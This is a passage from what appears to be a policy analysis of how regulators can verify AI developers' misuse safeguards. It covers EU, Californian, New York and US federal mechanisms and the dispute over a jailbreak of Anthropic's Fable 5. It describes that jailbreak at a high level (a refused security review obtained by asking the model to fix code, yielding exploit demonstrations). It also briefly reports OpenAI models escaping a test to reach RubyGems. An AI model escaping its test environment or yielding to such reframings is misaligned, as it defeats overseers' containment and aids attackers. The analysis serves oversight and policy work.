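Both inquiries matter for misuse safeguards because they raise the question of whether the Commission can examine a model before its release, although neither is about customers misusing a model.

The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on this. He described the AI Act as product legislation, centred on when a company places something on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, makes the same argument from the Act's definitions, which exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market and define a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market.

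The Act separately exempts research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Whether that exception covers the summer's incidents is debatable. The affected companies were real, but the developers had meant to run the tests in isolation, and the exception seems to have been written for planned trials. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

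The Commission has much clearer authority over safeguards on products now on sale than over prototypes that never went on sale or models that a company uses only internally. For products on sale, it can probably also demand records of pre-launch tests, since these help show whether the developer met its duties. A developer might argue that the Commission has no right to test an unguarded research model, even though such a model could be very useful to a thief or a dishonest employee.

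### Incident reports and safeguard failures

A regulator could learn from incident reports about failures that no test had found. Under the EU's code of practice, a report on a serious incident must include any failure or circumvention of the safeguards against systemic risks, and related patterns such as near misses, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the seven items required in the initial report do not include the information about safeguards, so it may arrive later.

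The EU AI Act requires a report only after a serious incident, meaning harm such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A universal jailbreak that a researcher finds and nobody exploits would not normally qualify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

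The reporting duty also relies on developers to comply. Soares reported that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A regulator that counts only the reports it receives will therefore undercount incidents.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on requiring developers to publish information. Its main obligations apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

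That last requirement lets outsiders learn whether a developer used evaluators, which they often don't know, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The law also doesn't require an independent audit. A broader California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably protect a company that had made proper checks and was still mistaken.

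The false-statement rule works best on specific claims. If a developer announced that nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing, while its files contained a report of one, the state's attorney general could use the report as evidence that the announcement was false. But the rule also gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague claims, which are harder to prove false.

The attorney general might not find that report until years later. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The public learns what kind of information is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the redaction was justified. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

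Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. As in the EU, a jailbreak that has caused no harm would rarely count as a reportable incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the Act does not require an independent audit, but the new office will give the state staff whose job is to read what developers submit.

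Other states may go further. According to Huxiu's commentary, an Illinois measure covers model development, and annual third-party audits are one way American state law indirectly applies to training, though the main disclosure duties still begin when a developer deploys a model.

### Access by agreement in Washington

The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements, such as those that let its testing centre, CAISI, examine developers' models. On 2 June 2026, the president signed an executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Anthropic worked with several agencies on the approach behind the order and has agreed to take part in a clearinghouse it created for software vulnerabilities. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't oblige a private company to open its systems to inspectors unless a statute authorises it.

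On 30 June, Anthropic promised to give selected government partners earlier access to its models and safeguards, assign technical staff to work with their evaluators, and provide computing power for government tests. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports before publishing them.

These commitments could give officials much of what the EU's second and third tools would. However, early access applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic did not say who decides whether a model qualifies. It set no deadline for notifying the government about a jailbreak and described no penalty for failing to do so. Anthropic wanted the rules to become "strong regulation" that applies equally to all leading developers.

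The US government has some powers it could use without a new AI law. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony when it investigates deceptive business claims, which could include claims about safeguards. In June, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline. But neither power was designed to test how well a classifier withstands attack.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). OpenAI supports the proposal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for evaluators with "employee-like access" who can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

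Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, following a July essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Hassabis would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Elon Musk suggested instead that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models. Rivals would have the necessary skill and little reason to be lenient, but a developer most wants to protect its secrets from them.

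Besides running tests, the financial authority that oversees stockbrokers can demand records and testimony from its members and expel those that refuse. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to be members. An AI standards body with voluntary membership would lack this leverage because a developer that disliked its findings could leave.

Any compulsory scheme must also specify who may act as an assessor. In the United States, an accounting firm must register with a public oversight board before it can audit a listed company, and the board inspects its audits. A similar licence for AI assessors would make it harder for developers to hire someone lenient or unqualified. It might also exclude the small red-teaming groups that find many of the jailbreaks, especially if the licensing rules give more weight to paperwork than to skill. The EU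 does not require a general licence. The Commission chooses experts for its own evaluations after considering their security precautions and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, and an obligation to fix what evaluators find. A law that requires access but lets a developer ignore the results might not improve safeguards, though it would still produce better information about them.

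### Employees and contractors who report problems

A regulator can ask better questions if someone inside the company tells it where to look. At the end of November 2025, the European Commission launched a channel for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if people wish. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it. The Commission's separate complaint tools require people to identify themselves, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

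At first, people who used the channel had little protection from retaliation. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted that legal protection would apply only from August 2026, although existing EU rules on reporting unsafe products might have covered some cases.

California's SB 53 protects a narrower group, employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who maintains a classifier would probably qualify, but a contractor who rates the model's answers probably would not and might have to rely on California's general employment law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's labour law already protects many workers, including some contractors, who report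 dangers to public health or safety.

The difference matters because contractors may see failures that permanent staff miss. Someone on Anthropic's contractor platforms might have noticed that the model answered questions it would normally have blocked, and could have reported this through the EU's channel.

Whistleblowers are most useful for exposing hidden actions, such as a manager raising a threshold before a product launch. They can't report a fault that nobody has noticed, and one person may misunderstand a decision made for good reasons. A tip is therefore a reason to request records or run a test, and the regulator needs the power to do both.

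### Arguments over compulsory access

The main argument for compulsory access is that voluntary access is least reliable when safeguards are weak, because the developer then has more to lose from an assessment and can delay it, limit it or choose a friendlier assessor. In a November open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, three civil society groups and their co-signatories pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results.

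Developers worry that inspectors will expose trade secrets. A classifier's design and training data may have taken years to develop, and an outside expert might later work for a competitor. The Commission's rules bind its experts to confidentiality. They also restrict who can see evidence in a case that may end in a fine. The accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can read unredacted documents, including those from rivals, but its own employees generally can't. People who read secrets under these rules will still remember them. But tax inspectors and competition authorities handle commercial secrets under similar rules, so secrecy seems a better reason to handle the information carefully than to refuse access.

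The security objection is stronger for misuse safeguards, since a leaked jailbreak can help attackers immediately. The Commission's power to switch off logging adds to the risk, because a developer that cannot record an inspector's activity may also fail to notice a thief using the inspector's account. Officials can reduce the danger by requesting only what a test requires. For example, they can check how a classifier scores 10,000 requests without a copy of the model's weights.

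Regulators may also lack the people to use their powers well. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The office therefore had little more than one safety specialist for each company that received the August requests. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI argued that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This seems sensible, because an unskilled test that finds nothing could give weak safeguards an official endorsement.

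Compulsion could also discourage informal cooperation like that between the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI in 2025. If every document might become evidence for a fine, lawyers would review it first, and staff might write less down. Regulators can limit this effect by treating promptly disclosed weaknesses more leniently than concealed ones. They can also hold the power to compel in reserve, so that developers cooperate informally because they know they could be forced to.

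Delay is harder to avoid. The AI Act does not generally require approval before release, so developers can repair a jailbreak without waiting for an inspector, but inspectors can be slow. The Commission sent its first requests in August, and in December it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to later ones. Before it can impose a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's original biology classifier after about two months, long before an investigation at this pace would have ended.

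The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or later if an investigation interrupts that period. It could therefore fine a developer for misleading it about a safeguard that is now outdated. To prove the case, however, officials would need the old classifier, its settings and its test records, and they can't test attacks on a version that the developer has deleted.

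## Disputed jailbreak reports and whether they lead to fixes

A regulator may learn about a weak safeguard from a jailbreak report long before any inspection begins. The report rarely settles whether the developer's claim was false, because people can agree on what the model did and still disagree about what it means. The developer may say that its safeguards were supposed to allow the request, that the method works but the output isn't dangerous, or that an attacker could get the same output from a weaker model that anyone can use. Anthropic gave versions of all three replies in June 2026, after the US government forced Fable 5 offline over a report that very few people had read.

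### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June but gave the less guarded Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners. Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, cite a person close to the company who said Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and received its approval.

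Researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then tested the model. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), it is unclear why they did so or when they first contacted Anthropic. The fullest public description of their report comes from Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure whom Anthropic had asked to review it. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to fix the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

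Anthropic later disclosed that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may be the code that Moussouris calls a test script, since checking that a patch works often means trying the exploit. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said these centred on such "proofs of concept".

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share its report. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic had what was probably the same report, but could only infer that this was the government's evidence.

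Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

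Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Freifeld and Shepardson, who report on a copy of the letter, write that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Knowing about that risk would not have helped Anthropic's engineers find the weakness.

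### The government's reasons and the company's replies

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the most detailed public defence of the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined, according to Sacks. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks also said the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

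Other officials gave further reasons:

- Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, and Anthropic had responded with "recklessness" (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).
- The government's own systems needed protection against a model this capable, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).
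- A group linked to China might already have gained access to Mythos (Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

A better classifier could address only the first of these reasons. It would do nothing about an intruder who already had access to Mythos, and it would not make government systems safer from other attackers. If all three reasons mattered, evidence about the Amazon jailbreak alone could not have shown whether the order was justified.

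Anthropic's side disputed much of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access in those conversations. In its public statement, Anthropic described the flaws in the demonstration as minor, already known, and ones that other public models could find without any bypass. It also argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no leading developer could release anything new.

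Moussouris went further, denying that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard at all. Defenders need a model that can fix a file, explain the fix and test it, so she concluded that Anthropic could not meaningfully remove the behaviour without making the model worse for them. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter shows how the profession regards this kind of help from a model, but it is weak evidence about what Amazon found, because her co-signatories had not read the report, as Moussouris acknowledged.

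The government still had good reason for concern. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself considered the model without safeguards too dangerous to release publicly. If people could easily get past the safeguards, the public version would pose much the same danger. Moussouris's argument is also awkward for Anthropic, because an attacker can ask for a fix as easily as a defender can and use it to locate the flaw.

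Neither side had a reviewer the other trusted. Anthropic chose Moussouris, who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Kahn, an unnamed source said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, which gave critics a reason to suspect retaliation, though Sacks denied any connection.

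### Whether weaker models gave the same help

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous, and anyone with the report could check it. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique is. Amazon's researchers used flaws they already knew about, which makes answers easy to verify but may also make the flaws easy to find. Someone using the same technique on harder code might have got help that no weaker model could give.

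A direct test would use the technique on Fable 5 with code containing flaws that Mythos 5 can find but Opus 4.8 cannot. If Fable 5 found those flaws, the jailbreak would have unlocked capabilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its published account describes no such test. Neither did the officials who claimed that the jailbreak opened the model's full cyber abilities. Outsiders therefore still cannot determine whether the jailbreak unlocked such capabilities, which is the most important factual question in the dispute.

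The government's analysis is no easier to examine. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the government's testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other government departments had not reviewed the order, and said that they did not need to.

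### What the new classifier fixed

On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300 attempts, all blocked, to support a block rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. Anthropic did not publish its number of attempts, and its figure covers only "the specific technique" in the report. Suppose the classifier stops 995 of 1,000 attempts that follow Amazon's method closely, but only 700 of 1,000 that ask for the same help in other ways. Anthropic's figure would be correct, but an attacker could easily get through by other means.

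Requests blocked by the new classifier went to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's own tests. If those tests were right, a blocked user could probably still get similar help from Opus 4.8, and the classifier reduced the danger very little. If they were wrong, the classifier was more useful, but the original jailbreak was also more serious than Anthropic had said.

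Anthropic acknowledged that its fix, a new classifier, would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. This partly supports Moussouris's prediction. Anthropic could block the behaviour after all, but only by making the model less useful to programmers and defenders.

Anthropic reported that CAISI thought highly of the safeguards, including the new classifier, but CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, so its silence does not suggest that it disagrees. Kessler pointed to CAISI when asked about the analysis behind the order, and Anthropic cited CAISI's researchers in defence of the safeguards, but the public can read neither assessment.

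### A scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. It drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

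Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results. In Anthropic's draft, the axes are:

| Axis | What assessors judge | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output that significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works on | One technique that works on many |
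| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | A single prompt that works almost at once |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | A technique that is already public |

Suppose a teacher builds a practice website whose login page lets visitors guess passwords without limit. A model refuses to check the site for weaknesses, but a student finds a wording that gets past the refusal, and the model points out the missing limit. The student posts the wording online. Ease of weaponization would score high because one prompt was enough, and discoverability would get the top score. But free scanning tools already report this weakness, so the capability gain is zero. Under the draft rules, that zero ends the scoring and the finding is rated CJS-0.

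The same output can get different scores at different times. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without its date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

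Assessors cannot lower the level set by the total score, but they can raise it if the score seems to underestimate the danger, for example because the developer has no quick way to fix the problem. Based on Anthropic's findings, Amazon's technique would score zero for capability gain and start at CJS-0. Moussouris considered the behaviour harmless, but if she was right that nobody could meaningfully fix it, assessors might have a reason to raise the level.

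### Should developers grade findings against themselves?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Developers also often keep their grading rubrics private, and one company may have little interest in a finding that another treats as critical.

A published scale solves only part of this problem. The rule against lowering a total does not prevent a developer from giving low scores from the start, and a zero for capability gain makes the other three scores irrelevant. The developer also chooses which tools to compare its model with, so if several companies release models with the same weakness, each can point to the others and give the finding a zero. Each zero might accurately reflect how little one more weak model adds to the risk, but no company would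 have a reason to fix the shared weakness.

There are good reasons to let the developer grade a report first. It can compare the output with what the model produces without safeguards, search its logs for other people using the technique, and start a repair within hours. Outside graders have interests too. A researcher may want a larger bounty, a competitor may want to embarrass the company, and the government in this case was in another dispute with the company at the time.

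The objection therefore seems strong against using a developer's score as evidence for a regulator, but weak against using it to decide what to repair first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. Company leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the decision would appear in published statistics. The capability score would also be fairly easy to check blind. A panel could rate how much each output would help an attacker without knowing whether it came from the jailbroken model or one of several weaker ones.

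### How often companies respond

Few reports get as much attention as Amazon's did. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center examine what usually happens after outsiders find a problem. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

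Most of those findings did not require a fix. The team classified 211 as adverse results that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of these met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. It also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case.

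The 86% of serious findings recorded as having no response may include some that companies acted on. To count as a response, a company had to describe a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Anthropic's account of the new classifier, which names Amazon's report, would qualify. A company that retrained a classifier after reading a university's paper, but didn't say so publicly, would be recorded as not having responded.

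Such quiet repairs are probably common. One round of retraining may address dozens of reports without anyone recording which report led to which change. Describing a repair in detail can also help attackers find weaknesses, and lawyers may worry that acknowledging a report will help someone sue later. Anthropic's February Risk Report, for example, mentions repaired jailbreaks without listing them, so readers could not match any of them to a published finding. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the share without any response would fall from 86% to 43%.

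The figure could also be too favourable, because a company can publicly document a measure that does not work. The findings cover safety hazards in general, so the study does not give a response rate for jailbreaks. Its conclusion that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted on a serious finding is better supported, and this is a problem for a regulator even if companies made most of the repairs.

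### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Some jailbreaks are never reported to anyone who could fix them. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but researchers had to apply, and those accepted had to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's terms barred them from disclosing jailbreaks without its express consent, even after it had fixed them. It was also unclear whether researchers could warn another company whose model had the same weakness.

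After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside pressure explains this openness, because Anthropic's channel for biological risks remained closed even though those risks are no less serious.

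Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directed people to buttons inside its products, which let users complain about a single answer but not explain how they had obtained it. SpaceXAI offered an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

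The two authors want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers could publish after a limited period, and the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long each company took to fix them. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has played a similar role in conventional software security since 1988. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's process. Their paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), argues that independent researchers can respond quickly to new problems and bring perspectives that a developer and its contractors lack.

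A clearinghouse would make it harder for a company to suppress a report, and its figures would fill much of the gap that Casper and colleagues found. But a collection of unfixed jailbreaks for every leading model would be very attractive to attackers, so the clearinghouse would need strong security. It could also do little if developers refused to work with it, and FLARE-AI still depends on their cooperation.

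### Testing the fix

When a company says it has fixed a jailbreak, it is making a new claim about robustness, and outsiders need evidence for that claim too. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had addressed the weakness and that its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute could not properly test that final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). It therefore could not confirm that the fix worked.

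The person who found a jailbreak should usually help retest it after a fix, because they know which parts of the method mattered and which they could change. They may also be too attached to their original idea, so a second tester who has seen the report but did not write it would be useful. Both should attack the version that customers use and look for other ways to get the same output instead of only repeating the original prompts. They also need to check how many ordinary requests the fixed version blocks.

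The result could be a short public entry that lists when the developer received the report, when it released the fix, who retested which configuration, and how many attempts succeeded before and after, without revealing anything about the jailbreak method. Until an outsider has retested the fix, the entry should read "fixed according to the developer".

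## What process rules and outcome rules require a regulator to check

A regulator can check whether a developer has fixed a jailbreak by asking for the record of the retest, which is evidence that the developer followed a process, or by attacking the product again, which gives evidence of the result. The regulator needs one or the other depending on how legislators wrote the rule.

Process requirements are in some ways easier to verify, because inspectors can read records. Outcome requirements can need less access inside the company, because anyone can attack a product that is on sale. But for both kinds of requirement, these checks leave out the part of verification that takes the most resources.

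### Rules about plans, actions and results

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. A technology-based rule prescribes an action, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney. A performance-based rule specifies a result, such as a limit on emissions. A management-based rule requires the company to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and, usually, carry it out. Most process requirements for misuse safeguards are management-based, since they require a developer to red-team its model and keep records but don't specify which classifier to build.

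In their analysis, the government can regulate results if it can measure them easily. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the technology. Management-based rules make most sense when results are hard to measure and companies differ or change quickly.

AI seems to fit that last description. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for management-based regulation of AI partly because the outputs of concern can be too numerous, too hard to define, or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. But their argument covers AI in general, from self-driving cars to hiring software. A regulator can measure how well one product resists a defined set of attacks much more easily than it can measure most harms from AI, so outcome rules have a better case for misuse safeguards than their argument suggests.

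Outcome rules also vary. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* separates rules about one cause of a problem from rules about the problem itself. For example, a law could require a model to withstand a specified attack test, or it could make the developer liable if someone uses the model to build a weapon. The table covers the first type, which a regulator can check before anyone gets hurt.

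| | Process requirement | Outcome requirement (resistance to attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Change logs, test records, interviews | Attack results, graded against an agreed measure of harm |
| Access | Internal records and staff | An ordinary account for the attack, plus a list of configurations and changes |
| Expertise | Auditors who can tell a serious test from a token one | Skilled attackers, and specialists who can recognise a dangerous answer |
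| Cost | Mostly staff time | High, and it rises steeply for well-hidden flaws |
| Frequency | One visit can cover a year of changes | After every significant change |
| How a developer could game it | Falsify records, omit known hazards, run easy tests | Train against the expected test, protect testers' accounts more strictly |
| Effect of a wrong pass | Weak safeguards gain official approval | The same, until somebody breaks them |
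| Effect of a wrong fail | Engineers move from testing to paperwork | A sound product leaves the market, or its developer blocks more harmless requests |

There is little data on which kind of rule works better. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched for systematic studies comparing performance-based rules with other kinds and found none, as they report in *Performance-Based Regulation* (2004), their summary of a workshop of regulators and researchers. In 2018 the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* still described such research as lacking, and advised regulators to choose a design they have the capacity to enforce.

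### Are process rules easier to verify?

Checking compliance with process rules is useful only if the required steps leave accurate and complete records, inspectors can judge whether the developer did the work properly, and the work improves the safeguards.

Required steps usually leave records, and the law can oblige developers to keep them. An inspector can therefore check months later what the developer did, whereas nobody can test the robustness of a classifier that the developer has since deleted. The exception is an accident that nobody noticed and so nobody recorded, as when a flag switched off both the classifiers and the logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

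It is much less certain that the records are true and complete, as American food safety illustrates. Under HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), food processors must identify what could contaminate their products, set limits at the critical points in production, and record whether they stay within them. Coglianese and Lazer report that the Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspector could check only the paperwork.

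Coglianese and Lazer point out that companies had little reason to list hazards that an inspector would be unlikely to spot, especially if they were expensive to fix. An AI developer is in the same position. The main reason to let it write its own plan is that it knows its weak points better than anyone, but that knowledge also helps it leave them out. Even so, three years into the fish programme, inspectors found that most processors' plans still broke the rules, so checking paperwork alone can reveal a lot of non-compliance when companies have not taken care to hide it.

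Judging the quality of the work is even harder. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw, but they could assess only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. A regulator working at that pace could miss some AI safeguards entirely, since Fable 5's original biology classifier lasted only about two months.

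Legislators could make inspection easier by writing more detailed rules. An inspector can't easily check compliance with a duty to carry out "appropriate" adversarial testing, since the developer can defend almost any test as appropriate. A duty to run 2,000 listed prompts after each update is easy to check, but adaptive attackers would not use those prompts. The steps that are easiest to verify therefore tend to be weak evidence of robustness. Some regulators compromise by writing general rules and adding detailed, non-binding guidance, though companies may come to treat the guidance as binding.

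In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) described a wider form of this problem. He argued that society expects more from audits than auditors can deliver, and that audits often have unintended effects on the organisations they examine. According to the London School of Economics, he found that organisations were adopting numerical measures of performance to make themselves "auditable". A developer might similarly count red-teaming hours because an auditor can check the total, then increase that total with easy tests. Power called such exercises "rituals of verification". An audit of this kind can reassure people without establishing whether the safeguards hold.

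Coglianese and Crum accept that companies may only "go through the motions" when they write their plans, and conclude that regulators or third parties will have to audit them, which is the usual remedy. If Power is right, those audits can become a formality too. More audits would help only if the auditors examine the safeguards themselves as well as the developer's system for managing them.

Some evidence suggests that the required work does good. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower toxic air pollution in US states with pollution-planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after HACCP rules. However, some of those companies had their own reasons to cooperate. A Massachusetts law required factories to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry the plans out. About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported doing at least some of what they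 had planned, but the state had presented planning as a way to find changes that made economic sense. A stronger classifier usually costs a developer money and annoys customers, so a regulator would have to check that the developer carried out its plan.

Enforcing only the requirement to fix every weakness found can backfire, because it gives developers a reason to stop looking. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company sees a 10% chance that a study of its operations will uncover a saving of $1 million, so the study is worth $100,000 to it on average. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will uncover a problem the regulator will force it to spend $2 million on, the company expects to lose $100,000, even before paying for the study. A regulator that orders developers to repair jailbreaks therefore also needs to check that they are seriously searching for them.

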